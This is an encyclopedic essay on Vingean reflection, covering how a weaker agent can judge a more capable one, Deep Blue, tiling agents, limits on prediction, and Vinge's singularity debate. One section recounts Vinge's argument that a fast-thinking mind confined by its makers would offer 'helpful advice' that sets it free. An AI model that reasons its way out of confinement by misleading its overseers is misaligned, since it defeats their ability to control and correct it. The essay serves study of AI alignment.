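# Vingean reflection: how to reason about, and when to trust, an agent more capable than oneself

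## The problem of trusting a mind you cannot predict

Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent whose exact actions the reasoner cannot predict because the agent is more capable. The term comes from research on AI safety, where the agent is usually a program that someone is deciding whether to build or run. It is named after Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer who wrote about how hard it is to predict what a smarter mind would do. People face a mild form of the same problem when they hire an expert because the expert knows more than they do.

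*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI), contrasts a "smart" military drone with an artificial general that a government might put in charge of a war. Existing methods of program verification could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, because people can write the rules down and check the program against them. The general is harder to trust because it has far more autonomy and more chances to shape the future, and it may come up with strategies that nobody expected. Those strategies are also the reason to appoint it. The government wants an agent that will choose better than its own staff in situations that no one has listed, so the staff cannot approve the general by checking its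 choices beforehand.

### Actions, results and the quality of reasoning

To see what the government could know about the general instead, it helps to distinguish three things. The first is the general's next action, such as sending a division across a particular river on Tuesday. The second is the result of its actions, such as a victory by winter with few civilian deaths. The third is the quality of its reasoning, which covers both what it is trying to achieve and how well it works out how to achieve it.

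Someone can have any one of these without the others. A fine commander whose army is too small to win can reason well and still lose. A mediocre commander who has only fought weak opponents has a record that predicts wins over other weak opponents and not much else. A clerk who saw every order in advance might still not know whether the orders would lead to victory.

With ordinary prediction, an engineer checking a drone can ask what it will do if a civilian vehicle enters the target area and expect a definite answer. In Vingean reflection, we can't predict the agent's specific actions, so we have to judge it by the result we expect and the quality of its reasoning.

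The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that played the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes how the programmers decided to run Deep Blue without knowing which moves it would make, how Kasparov would reply, or how the game would end. They did know how the program searched the tree of possible moves and countermoves. From that they reached a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win rather than lose, and that it was reasoning effectively to that end. Both parts of the belief matter, because effective reasoning towards the wrong end would be worse than incompetence, certainly in the case of the general.

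Soares and Fallenstein argue that good test results do not remove the need to examine a system's reasoning. Their example is an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002, in which an evolutionary search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular alternating signal. The program found a way to use the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit gave the right result on the bench, but it would presumably have produced no signal if installed far from other computers. Test results are a guide to new situations only to the extent that whatever produced them still operates there, and judging that requires some idea of how the system works. Soares and Fallenstein therefore think that extensive testing plus a gut feeling is too little to go on when mistakes could be catastrophic.

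### The principle and where the names come from

The problem rests on the Vingean principle that a less capable agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one in a domain too complex for perfect play. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a careful child already knows a best reply to every position, so no machine can find a better one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this exception for domains that are extremely simple and sufficiently closed. Chess is too large to qualify, and war is even larger and not closed. The principle is a premise here, and whether it holds as widely as its supporters think needs a separate argument.

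The vocabulary is recent, and a small group of researchers produced most of it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents whose decision procedures approve building very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Soares and Fallenstein credit them with naming the Vingean principle, after Vinge's 1993 essay on smarter-than-human minds. Soares and Fallenstein then used "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about smarter agents in a way that respects the principle, and the following year they wrote a report on the subject, *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares).

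Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that it is a good idea to run), has separate entries for Vinge's Principle, Vingean uncertainty and Vingean reflection. It also has an entry for *Vinge's Law*, the rule that an author cannot write a realistic character who is much smarter than the author. This version is the closest to Vinge's own experience. He once tried a story along the lines of the first human with amplified intelligence, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

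### Confidence about the end, doubt about the next move

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of an agent's next action while being confident of the result its actions will bring. For example, as an onlooker becomes more convinced that a chess program is strong, they can grow surer that it will win and less sure where it will move next.

Knowing more about the result of a game than about its moves can look paradoxical, since the moves determine the result. Arbital answers with a thought experiment. An onlooker watches Deep Blue and puts a probability on each of its possible moves. Even someone who knows only the rules can do this. If there are twenty legal moves, the onlooker can give each one 5 per cent, and over many such turns, moves given 5 per cent will be played about 5 per cent of the time. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery, using the odds that the onlooker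 would assign to Deep Blue. The onlooker's forecast for any single turn is therefore the same for both players, yet the onlooker expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly. So the onlooker believes something about Deep Blue that the odds on its moves don't capture.

Suppose RandomBlue plays a move to which its human opponent had given a low probability. This is good news for the opponent, because RandomBlue picks its moves by lottery and has probably picked a poor one. The same move from Deep Blue is bad news. Deep Blue plays whichever move it rates highest, so it must have rated this move above the one the opponent thought best, and the most likely explanation is that the move is stronger than it looked. The opponent can learn this from Deep Blue's choice only because of a prior belief about how Deep Blue chooses.

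Vingean uncertainty does not by itself justify trust, because it is a combination of beliefs that people can hold on bad grounds. A minister who feels sure that the artificial general will win, but has no idea how, has Vingean uncertainty whether or not the general is any good. The people who ran Deep Blue had a reason for their confidence because they knew how its search worked.

### Logical omniscience

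The gap between Deep Blue and RandomBlue exists only because the onlooker cannot think far enough ahead. Soares and Fallenstein explain this limitation with a box that has one opening at the top and two chutes at the bottom. Inside is a Rube Goldberg contraption that takes a ball and drops it into one of the chutes. Someone who doesn't know which contraption is in the box may be unsure where the ball will come out. This is ordinary uncertainty about a fact, and probability theory handles it well. But someone with the full plans may still not know, because the mechanism is too complicated to trace. Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty.

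Standard probability theory idealises reasoners as logically omniscient, meaning that they already know every consequence of what they believe. Under this assumption, a reasoner who knows exactly how a machine works cannot be uncertain about which chute a ball will come out of.

A reasoner with logical omniscience would never face the problem of the artificial general. Given the general's program, it would know what order the general would issue in response to every possible report from the front. It might not know which reports would arrive, since logic alone cannot settle that, but it could check the order for each possible report and reject the general if any looked bad. It would also have no use for the general's cleverness, because another agent could be better informed but could not be better at working out what follows from the information.

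Many of the standard tools for studying reasoning carry this idealisation with them. Soares and Fallenstein name game theory, standard probability theory and Bayesian networks (diagrams that show how uncertain facts depend on one another). An obvious way to judge a plan that involves a smarter agent is backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back to the first. But the planner would have to know what the smarter agent would do at each point, and a planner who knew that would be just as smart. Expected utility maximisation, the usual model of rational choice, has an agent pick the option with the best average outcome in its own judgement. In the abstract of their report, Fallenstein and Soares fault this framework for failing to reflect the Vingean principle. They turn to agents that reason about other agents by formal proof, though an agent that must prove its successor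 safe runs into other difficulties.

### Reasoning about a successor

Much of this work concerns successors, which are agents that another agent builds, or becomes by changing its own code. In both cases the earlier agent has to approve the later one. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the earlier agent must decide without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, what internal state the successor will be in, or what it will do.

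An agent that cannot predict what a more capable successor will observe or do can still make general claims about the successor's behavior. The agent cannot establish that the successor will cross the river on Tuesday, but it may be able to establish that, whatever the successor observes, the successor will take no action that it expects to kill civilians. The agent can sometimes establish such a claim from the way the successor makes decisions, without working through a single decision. In the study of tiling agents, the rule is that the successor's particular observations, states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is some".

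*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example of what happens to a theory of trust that ignores this rule. It says that one agent trusts another, relative to a given set of possible modifications, when it would not prefer to make any of them to the other agent if it had the chance. This definition covers an AI system's attitude to its own later self, and also a human's attitude to an AI system, which corresponds to the government's position in the case of the general.

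Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns an idealised agent that chooses its entire policy in one computation, fixing an action for every observation it could ever make. The theorem assumes that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, so the two are worth exactly the same. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, and by the definition it trusts its later self.

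The proof is only a few lines long, and the three researchers find the result unsatisfying. A single calculation selects every response in advance, so no earlier agent really trusts a later one. A powerful agent also couldn't be built this way, because no such calculation would be feasible. The researchers therefore require any theorem of this kind to follow the Vingean principle. Such a theorem must allow for an agent that cannot predict what the other will do, and must derive trust from more abstract properties of the other agent.

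Their next agent comes closer. It considers each response separately, unsure of how it will choose the others, and again they can prove that it does not strictly prefer to modify itself. But the proof needs an extra assumption, that the agent never gets stuck with choices that each look best given the others but are poor in combination. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the result relies too heavily on this assumption. The agent trusts itself because it believes that its decisions are good, but nothing about how it decides supports that belief. A government that appointed the general because it believed that such generals usually decide well would have the same problem.

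### Another minute of thought

The same problem arises for a single agent whose code never changes. A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute before moving cannot know what that minute will produce. If the player did know, there would be no reason to spend the minute thinking. So the player has to decide whether to leave the move to a slightly later self, who will have seen more of the position but whose conclusion is still unknown.

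People often trust their own future thinking without being able to predict it, on the same grounds that Deep Blue's programmers had for trusting their program. A player who spends another minute on a move expects the extra thought to aim at winning and to be reasonably competent. Arbital points out that a player who expected those further thoughts to aim at losing would not spend the minute. Someone very tired or very angry may doubt the competence of their further thinking and leave a decision until morning.

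Arbital also describes Vingean reflection as the study of how an agent wants to think, which may differ from how it currently thinks. An agent is reflectively stable when it already thinks the way it wants to. A player is not reflectively stable if he knows that thinking for a long time makes him talk himself out of good moves and he would change this habit if he could.

### Where to look for evidence

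No one has put an AI general in command of a war, so evidence about trusting an agent without being able to predict it has to come from narrower settings. The most useful settings have a clear gap in ability between two parties, a decision for the weaker party to make, and a way to find out whether its trust was sound. Chess and Go meet these conditions unusually well, because people have played many games against programs stronger than themselves, and because some opponents have since beaten Go programs that counted as superhuman. Unlike wars, however, board games are closed worlds with an agreed winner. Vinge's claim that the future beyond superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen concerns the opposite extreme, where even the result is unpredictable. The thesis that very different agents will pursue similar subgoals falls somewhere between these extremes.

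In mathematical models of successors, better-informed advisers and all-powerful provers, theorists assume that one party is clearly stronger and can then work out exactly what the weaker one may conclude. These assumptions may not fit any real system. Experiments in which programs test their own successors, or weaker judges evaluate stronger AI systems, are less exact but use actual software.

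## Can a weaker mind predict a stronger one?

The Vingean principle rests on a short argument by contradiction. Suppose an onlooker is a weaker chess player than Deep Blue but can name the move Deep Blue would make in any position before the chess clock runs out. The onlooker could then play those moves against Kasparov, or anyone else, and get the same results as Deep Blue. That would make the onlooker as strong as Deep Blue, which contradicts the assumption. So there must be positions in which the onlooker cannot name Deep Blue's move in time. Arbital points out that anyone who writes a program to play superhuman chess therefore gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without the help of a machine.

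The argument works because, in chess, anyone who knows the right move can make it. It covers skill at deciding but not at carrying decisions out. A spectator may know that a tennis champion is about to serve wide and still be unable to hit that serve. The argument also assumes that both parties have the same information. A staff officer who thinks as well as the artificial general may still fail to predict an order that depends on a report the officer hasn't read.

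In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines guessing Kasparov's next move, and then the next move of a lesser grandmaster in the same position. With only a modest knowledge of chess, he would guess whichever move looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both players.

The principle doesn't hold in reverse, because an agent that nobody can predict may still be weak. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, is one example. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives another, a program that searches possibilities people find hard to think about. Its strategies may surprise everyone even though it is less competent than a person overall.

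### From chess to superintelligence

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, applies the argument to a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. He claims that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. His proof is that a person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

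In chess, "stronger" clearly means winning more often, but "smarter" has no such clear meaning, and the proof works only if a person would become smarter merely by making the same decisions. That holds if being smarter means getting better results, but not if it includes understanding why the decisions are good, since someone could copy them without understanding them. Yampolskiy seems to accept this gap, because *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the proof in a table of such results, marks it as not rigorous, and questions the definition of "superhuman".

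The proof doesn't establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. A beginner who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still be certain that it will never make an illegal one, if it chooses only from a list of legal moves. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, by which no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever produce some particular output. That limit would hold however intelligent the checker was. Besides, an engineer needs a guarantee about only one program, and can design it to be easy to check.

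### How complex a predictor must be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a related result that avoids the vague word "smarter". The result concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It has learned to predict the sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and Legg measures a predictor's complexity the same way.

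For any predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. To build it, run the predictor before any symbols have appeared and write down the opposite of its guess, then run it on the sequence so far and do the same for each later symbol. The program that generates this sequence is the predictor plus a small, fixed amount of code for flipping the answers, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the flipping code takes 50, the predictor always gets wrong some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. So a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. Legg assumes that the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, so none of these can make up for a predictor that is too simple. Random guessing doesn't help either, because the generating program can work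 out which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one.

The sequence that defeats the predictor contains a copy of it, which adds to the imitation argument. Deep Blue's moves don't depend on what an onlooker expects, but an agent that can work out someone's forecast of its behaviour can deliberately do something else.

Legg's theorem concerns predictors that can learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity. A simple predictor may still do very well on one complex sequence. In Legg's example, a predictor always guesses 0, and the sequence is a million random digits followed by 0s forever. The sequence is far more complex than the predictor, but the predictor is right every time once the random digits end. Similarly, a person could foresee much of what one complicated agent does if its behaviour settled into a pattern.

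Legg also showed that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, at least from some point on, reaches the nth symbol within 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Any machine that spends at most a fixed number of steps on each symbol eventually meets this condition, so no practical machine could keep producing a sequence that requires a complex predictor. The obstacle to predicting a machine that runs undisturbed by outside events is therefore computing time. Legg's short predictor runs every program up to a certain length and keeps those whose output matches the symbols seen so far. By the hundredth symbol, it has to run about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> programs for that many steps each.

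### Unlimited time and solved games

A person could, in principle, predict Deep Blue's next move by working through its program with pencil and paper. If the program examines a hundred million positions before moving, this would take about 190 years at one position a minute without sleep. The imitation argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a player who is weaker under the same conditions. A person with a copy of the program and 190 years for each move would play exactly as well as Deep Blue.

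"More capable" therefore has to mean more capable within some limit on time and other resources. For someone who has the program, a more capable agent is little more than a faster one, because the program supplies the method and the person lacks only speed. For everyone else, the method matters too. If two players think at the same pace for the same time, the one who knows which lines of play to ignore will usually win. Unlimited time alone would not let someone without Deep Blue's program predict its moves. They could search chess to the end and play perfectly, but they would not know when Deep Blue was going to make a mistake.

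Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, considers how much computing a prediction needs. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems solvable in a given number of steps cannot be solved in far fewer. So in general there may be no shortcut, and predicting an agent's choices might take as much computing as the agent spends making them. But Aaronson also points out that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. The staff who oversee the artificial general could run the same program on a second computer of the same kind, give it the same reports, and read each order before the general issues it. The prediction would be perfect as long as no randomness affected either computer, but the staff would have had to build a predictor as capable as the general. They would also still have to decide whether the order was a good one.

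For a similar reason, the argument doesn't apply to noughts and crosses. A child who knows the best replies may be unable to predict the machine's next move, since several moves can be equally good. But the child is not the weaker player, so there is no contradiction to derive. Yudkowsky adds that this is true only while the machine is confined to the board. If it could turn some of its transistors into a radio and pay a bystander to punch the child, the domain would be much more complicated, and the child wouldn't know the best replies.

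### Recognising a move one could not have found

Someone who can't predict a move may still see that it is good once it has been made. Perhaps nobody can find the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number with hundreds of digits, but if somebody names them, anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying. Proof checking also relies on answers being easier to check than to find.

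In chess, recognising a good move cannot be much easier than finding one, at least when a single move is shown without explanation. A player who could reliably recognise the best move on sight would play perfectly, because they could check every legal move, perhaps thirty of them, and choose the one that passed. So a weaker player must sometimes fail to recognise good moves. Recognition has a larger advantage when there are too many options to try, as with finding the prime factors of a large number, or when the stronger party supplies something extra, such as an explanation. A beginner who would never have thought of giving up a queen may be able to confirm that it wins after someone shows them how each possible reply leads to checkmate.

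Yudkowsky describes a case where recognition fails too. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might have understood a proposal to run river water over its surfaces, but they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a good solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. His example assumes that nobody runs the machine or explains it to them. If they had stood in the room while it ran, they would have felt the air get cooler, but they would not have known whether it was safe to leave running all summer. The staff would be in a similar position with an order that made sense only given facts the general knew and they didn't.

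### Predicting most of the moves

The imitation argument shows only that the weaker player must sometimes be wrong. Suppose an onlooker has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each of a program's moves, independently of the others. The chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13 per cent, and the onlooker gets two of the 40 wrong on average. Real mistakes would probably cluster in difficult positions, so the onlooker would predict more than 13 per cent of games perfectly but make more mistakes in the rest.

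Someone who correctly predicts 95 per cent of the program's moves can still be a far weaker player. If they played their own forecasts, their moves would differ from the program's only where a forecast was wrong, so the whole difference in strength would come from those moves. Many of the moves they predict correctly may be easy ones, such as recapturing a piece. A high average accuracy is therefore little reassurance against one disastrous order from the general. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. His proof doesn't establish how often the weaker party will be wrong, so it doesn't support that rule.

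In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) define partial prediction precisely. They consider observers who have watched an agent in one environment and know how its decisions turned out, but cannot look inside it. The researchers assume that the agent correctly understands the effects of its decisions in that environment and always chooses what it expects to turn out best. If the environment then changes, the agent is weakly predictable if the observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

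In a medical example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The observers know exactly how often each combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome has occurred. The system then has to treat patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the earlier data equally well. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80 per cent. In the other, the first succeeds for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. The observers don't know which model the system has learned, so they cannot rule out either choice.

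The observers in this example are as clever as the agent, but they lack information about what it believes, and more thinking would not help. They have a better chance of predicting it, loosely speaking, when the new condition was already common in the data they saw. Weak predictability would often be enough for safety. The staff need not know which of three towns the general will take if they can rule out an attack on a fourth that is full of refugees.

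### Chaos limits the stronger mind too

Some things are unpredictable however clever the predictor is. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow rapidly into large ones. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, calculates this growth for an idealised game in which a frictionless ball bounces between three round discs. If the ball is slightly off course, it strikes a different point on the disc, where the surface faces a slightly different way. For a disc of radius R, the difference in angle is at least the error in the ball's position divided by R. The bounce doubles that difference, and the ball then travels a distance of at least L to the next disc, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. If R is 2 centimetres and L is 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

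An error the width of an atom, 10<sup>-10</sup> metres, therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disc. By then nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Someone who can measure the ball's position only to the nearest millimetre loses track after about two bounces, and measuring ten million times more precisely lets them predict about ten more. Quantum mechanics prevents any further improvement.

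An onlooker cannot foresee Deep Blue's move in chess, but another copy of Deep Blue can, and a better player will foresee more of its moves than a worse one. In pinball, however, a better mind has no advantage in predicting the ball's path past a dozen bounces. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the weather more than ten days ahead as the classic natural example of this limit, and notes that statistical forecasts, such as those based on historical averages, may still be possible. It also argues that parts of the human brain behave chaotically, with errors growing in less than a second. If so, running a second copy, which works for predicting a computer program, would fail for those aspects of a person's behaviour.

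Skilled pinball players mostly avoid the chaos. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that will return it to them, which keeps the game predictable. A clever general would presumably also prefer plans that keep events predictable, and a weaker opponent can predict that preference. AI Impacts considers a story in which an AI system says something that slightly alters a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that kills everyone. Even someone less intelligent than the system can doubt that it could plan this in advance, because it would have to foresee the outcome of a chaotic process somewhere along the chain. This doubt applies only to plans that are fixed at the start. An agent that can watch events and correct its course needs only short forecasts. AI Impacts notes, for example, that people might partly control the weather, by means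 such as cloud seeding, if they adjusted what they did every day.

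## Vinge's claim that the future beyond superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen

The imitation argument shows that a weaker mind must sometimes be wrong about a stronger one's next move. Vernor Vinge made a larger claim, that people cannot foresee what the world will be like once minds smarter than theirs are shaping it. He came to this idea through fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in *Analog* in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is amplified by a link to a computer. Vinge never wrote the important sequel, about the first amplified human. He did attempt a similar story, which John Campbell rejected. Campbell's letter began, in Vinge's account as quoted on Arbital, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

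In *True Names and Other Dangers*, a 1987 collection of his stories, Vinge wrote that he had simply extrapolated from existing technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than their own has this problem, however skilled they are, and that everyone else will have it too once such intelligences exist. He had already written on the theme in "First Word", a piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, and he developed it in 1993 in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

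### The wall across the future

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought this intelligence could be a computer, a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, people who become superhuman by working very closely with computers, or people whose brains have been improved through biology. He based the date mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

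Vinge expected a sharp break because creatures differ in how fast they solve problems. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try things out in the world. People can do this in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran the same kind of simulation much faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and people. They could also design better machines, a possibility the mathematician I. J. Good had described in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion".

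The phrase "an opaque wall across the future" comes from a passage about "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do. They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead. According to Vinge, they were now finding that careful extrapolation reached the unknowable in the near future, so that even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a post-human world.

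As Vinge introduces it, the wall limits one method, in which a writer extends present trends and then describes the people who live with the results. The method fails once the most important characters are smarter than the writer. The experience of a few novelists is reasonable evidence of this, but not much evidence about other methods.

### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguishes two ways of being superhuman while arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that, over some years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set the prisoner free. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters.

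Vinge calls this weak superhumanity, a human-level mind that runs very fast. He thought it would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years to the prisoner. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. Vinge found it hard to say exactly what such a mind would be like, so he asked by analogy whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed weak superhumanity, but that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future.

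The distinction affects how much people can foresee. A weakly superhuman mind has only thoughts that a person could have, given enough time. Someone could in principle predict what it will do, but far too late for the prediction to be useful. Extra time may not help with a strongly superhuman mind, just as it may not help the dog.

### Characters smarter than their author

The same distinction helps explain how authors get around Vinge's Law. A novelist can create a convincing weakly superhuman character by spending a month on a plan that the character makes in a second. Detective writers can also choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, so that the detective appears to deduce something the author never had to work out.

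An author also decides what happens. If a genius in a story has a plan to win a war, the author can write that the war was won and leave out most of the plan. The reader then knows the outcome but not how the genius achieved it, much like the onlooker who expects Deep Blue to win. This works less well when the author has to show the plan, because a careful reader may notice that it succeeded only by luck.

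Vinge's own solutions were mostly indirect. The Alexandrian, a website that reviewed "Bookworm, Run!", says he approached the incomprehensible part of the story from the side, and that his many solutions to this problem defined his career. In his later Zones stories, he changed the laws of nature instead. Technology in a region called the Slow Zone stops improving after a few hundred years, so a human author can still write about the people there, while superhuman minds can exist elsewhere in the same universe. Vinge said in 1998 that this gave him a place to play with the different possibilities. He also said that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for a force of nature, as with the Zones themselves in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Readers wouldn't expect to follow the thoughts of such a creation.

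### Two versions of the claim

"The future is unknowable" could mean that nobody can know anything about the world after superhuman intelligence, or that present models of the world will stop working and people will need new ones. Vinge sometimes conflated the two. In the passage about Campbell's letter, he wrote that "new models must be applied", the milder claim, and then that the world will "pass beyond our understanding", which sounds like the stronger one.

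Vinge's wording in 1993 mostly supports the milder claim. He called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded", then changed "our models" to "our old models" in a revised version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). If people have to discard only their old models, they may be able to build better ones.

Vinge also described a good deal of the future that he said could not be foreseen. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at very different speeds, some far faster than speech or writing. He thought parts of a self could be copied and merged, and a mind could grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on. He concluded that the usual ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they assume separate, unchanging minds with slow connections between them. He also expected plenty of work for human-level minds inside larger ones, and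 thought some of them would have a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital.

These are guesses, but he supported some of them with arguments that don't depend on knowing how a superhuman mind thinks. For example, he argued that a mind of fixed capacity could not really live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. A mind with a limited number of possible states must eventually return to one it has been in before, so anyone who wants to live indefinitely has to increase their mind's capacity.

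In 1998, Vinge accepted "prediction horizon" as part of what he had meant by "singularity". He had borrowed "singularity" from mathematics and general relativity, where a simple, smooth model fails at some point and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything would become infinite. For example, a formula in which the world's population doubles in less and less time can give an infinite population on a certain date, but it will have stopped describing the real population well some time before then.

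### The 1998 debate

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea so that it would be properly examined. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members were interested in how technology might transform human life. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later reprinted comments from the debate under the same title. Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever think as well as humans, but he noted that the most frequent criticism this time was of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

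The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if the stronger claim were true, and nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well, since no action would have foreseeable consequences. Vinge himself had written in 1993 that people could still choose the starting conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche. This is good advice only if some choices lead to predictably better results than others. Vinge added that the right choice might not be clear, which is a weaker claim than that nothing can be known.

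Bostrom also suggested predicting the distant future by asking what the builders of a superintelligence are likely to value. The builders are in a position to influence its values, and with advanced technology it could reshape the world to fit those values. Each plausible set of values would lead towards a particular final state. Bostrom added that some forecasts, such as that a superintelligence would spread through space, don't depend on knowing its values.

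This method works in chess because the rules define winning and Deep Blue's programmers made it aim at winning. Bostrom's forecast needs the equivalent for the whole world, a known goal and a superintelligence that aims at it. He acknowledged that the builders might make a serious mistake and produce a superintelligence with values they never intended, in which case knowing the builders' values would be of little use. Even if they made no mistake, people might not be able to work out what followed. In his example, a person who knew that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible might still have no idea what physical structures this would require, because they would lack the logical omniscience to deduce them.

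The physicist Michael Nielsen objected to treating the future as either predictable or not. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain who would win, but people had good reason to put a high probability on Clinton. Nielsen thought that forecasts about a world with superhuman AI would be less reliable than forecasts today but could still be useful, above all for ruling things out. Special relativity gives strong grounds for thinking that no mind, however intelligent, will send signals faster than light. People can also discover new limits on superhuman technology without knowing what the technology will be. In 1982, researchers used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

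Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found some clear goals that would remain out of reach. But we can infer little from these limits about what most people care about. Even if signals cannot travel faster than light, humanity could go extinct or enter a golden age. Nielsen accepted that such constraints might not be very interesting, and he was not sure that anyone could say much about future social and political institutions.

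### Goldfish and insects

Hanson criticized the analogy that people are to superhuman minds as goldfish are to people, which had made the claim seem plausible. He argued that it ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that no mind can understand one ranked much higher. Theories of language, logic and computation instead distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and restricted ones, which cannot. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Since people are capable of it, Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain a superhuman mind to them. Groups of people already understand things that none of their members understands alone.

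*Re: The Singularity*, a contribution to the same argument, gives the basic reason. A person can act as a universal computer by working through any program one step at a time, and so can compute anything a computer can, at least until memory runs out.

Hanson's argument is a good reason to expect that people could understand superhuman minds after the fact, but a weaker reason to expect that they could foresee what those minds will do. A patient teacher could have explained the air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century, but nobody at the time could have predicted it. Such an explanation also requires a teacher who is willing to give it honestly. Working through a program by hand can be far too slow, as in the case of the 190 years per chess move, and the person may follow every step correctly without seeing what the steps are for.

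Vinge had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He said that his intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but that several of his reasons depended on assumptions about superhuman minds, such as comparisons with large networks of computers. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's and which relied on vast processing outside its awareness. It would seem much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People might understand what it wanted and how it chose between options, even with no hope of tracing where its hunches came from.

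Hal Finney, in the first of the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), considered a harsher analogy, in which people are to superhuman intelligence as insects are to people. He argued that insects predict human behaviour in as much detail as they need. A butterfly avoids large animals, which is a sound policy because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without knowing what people are thinking. By analogy, people might predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that matter to them and miss the rest.

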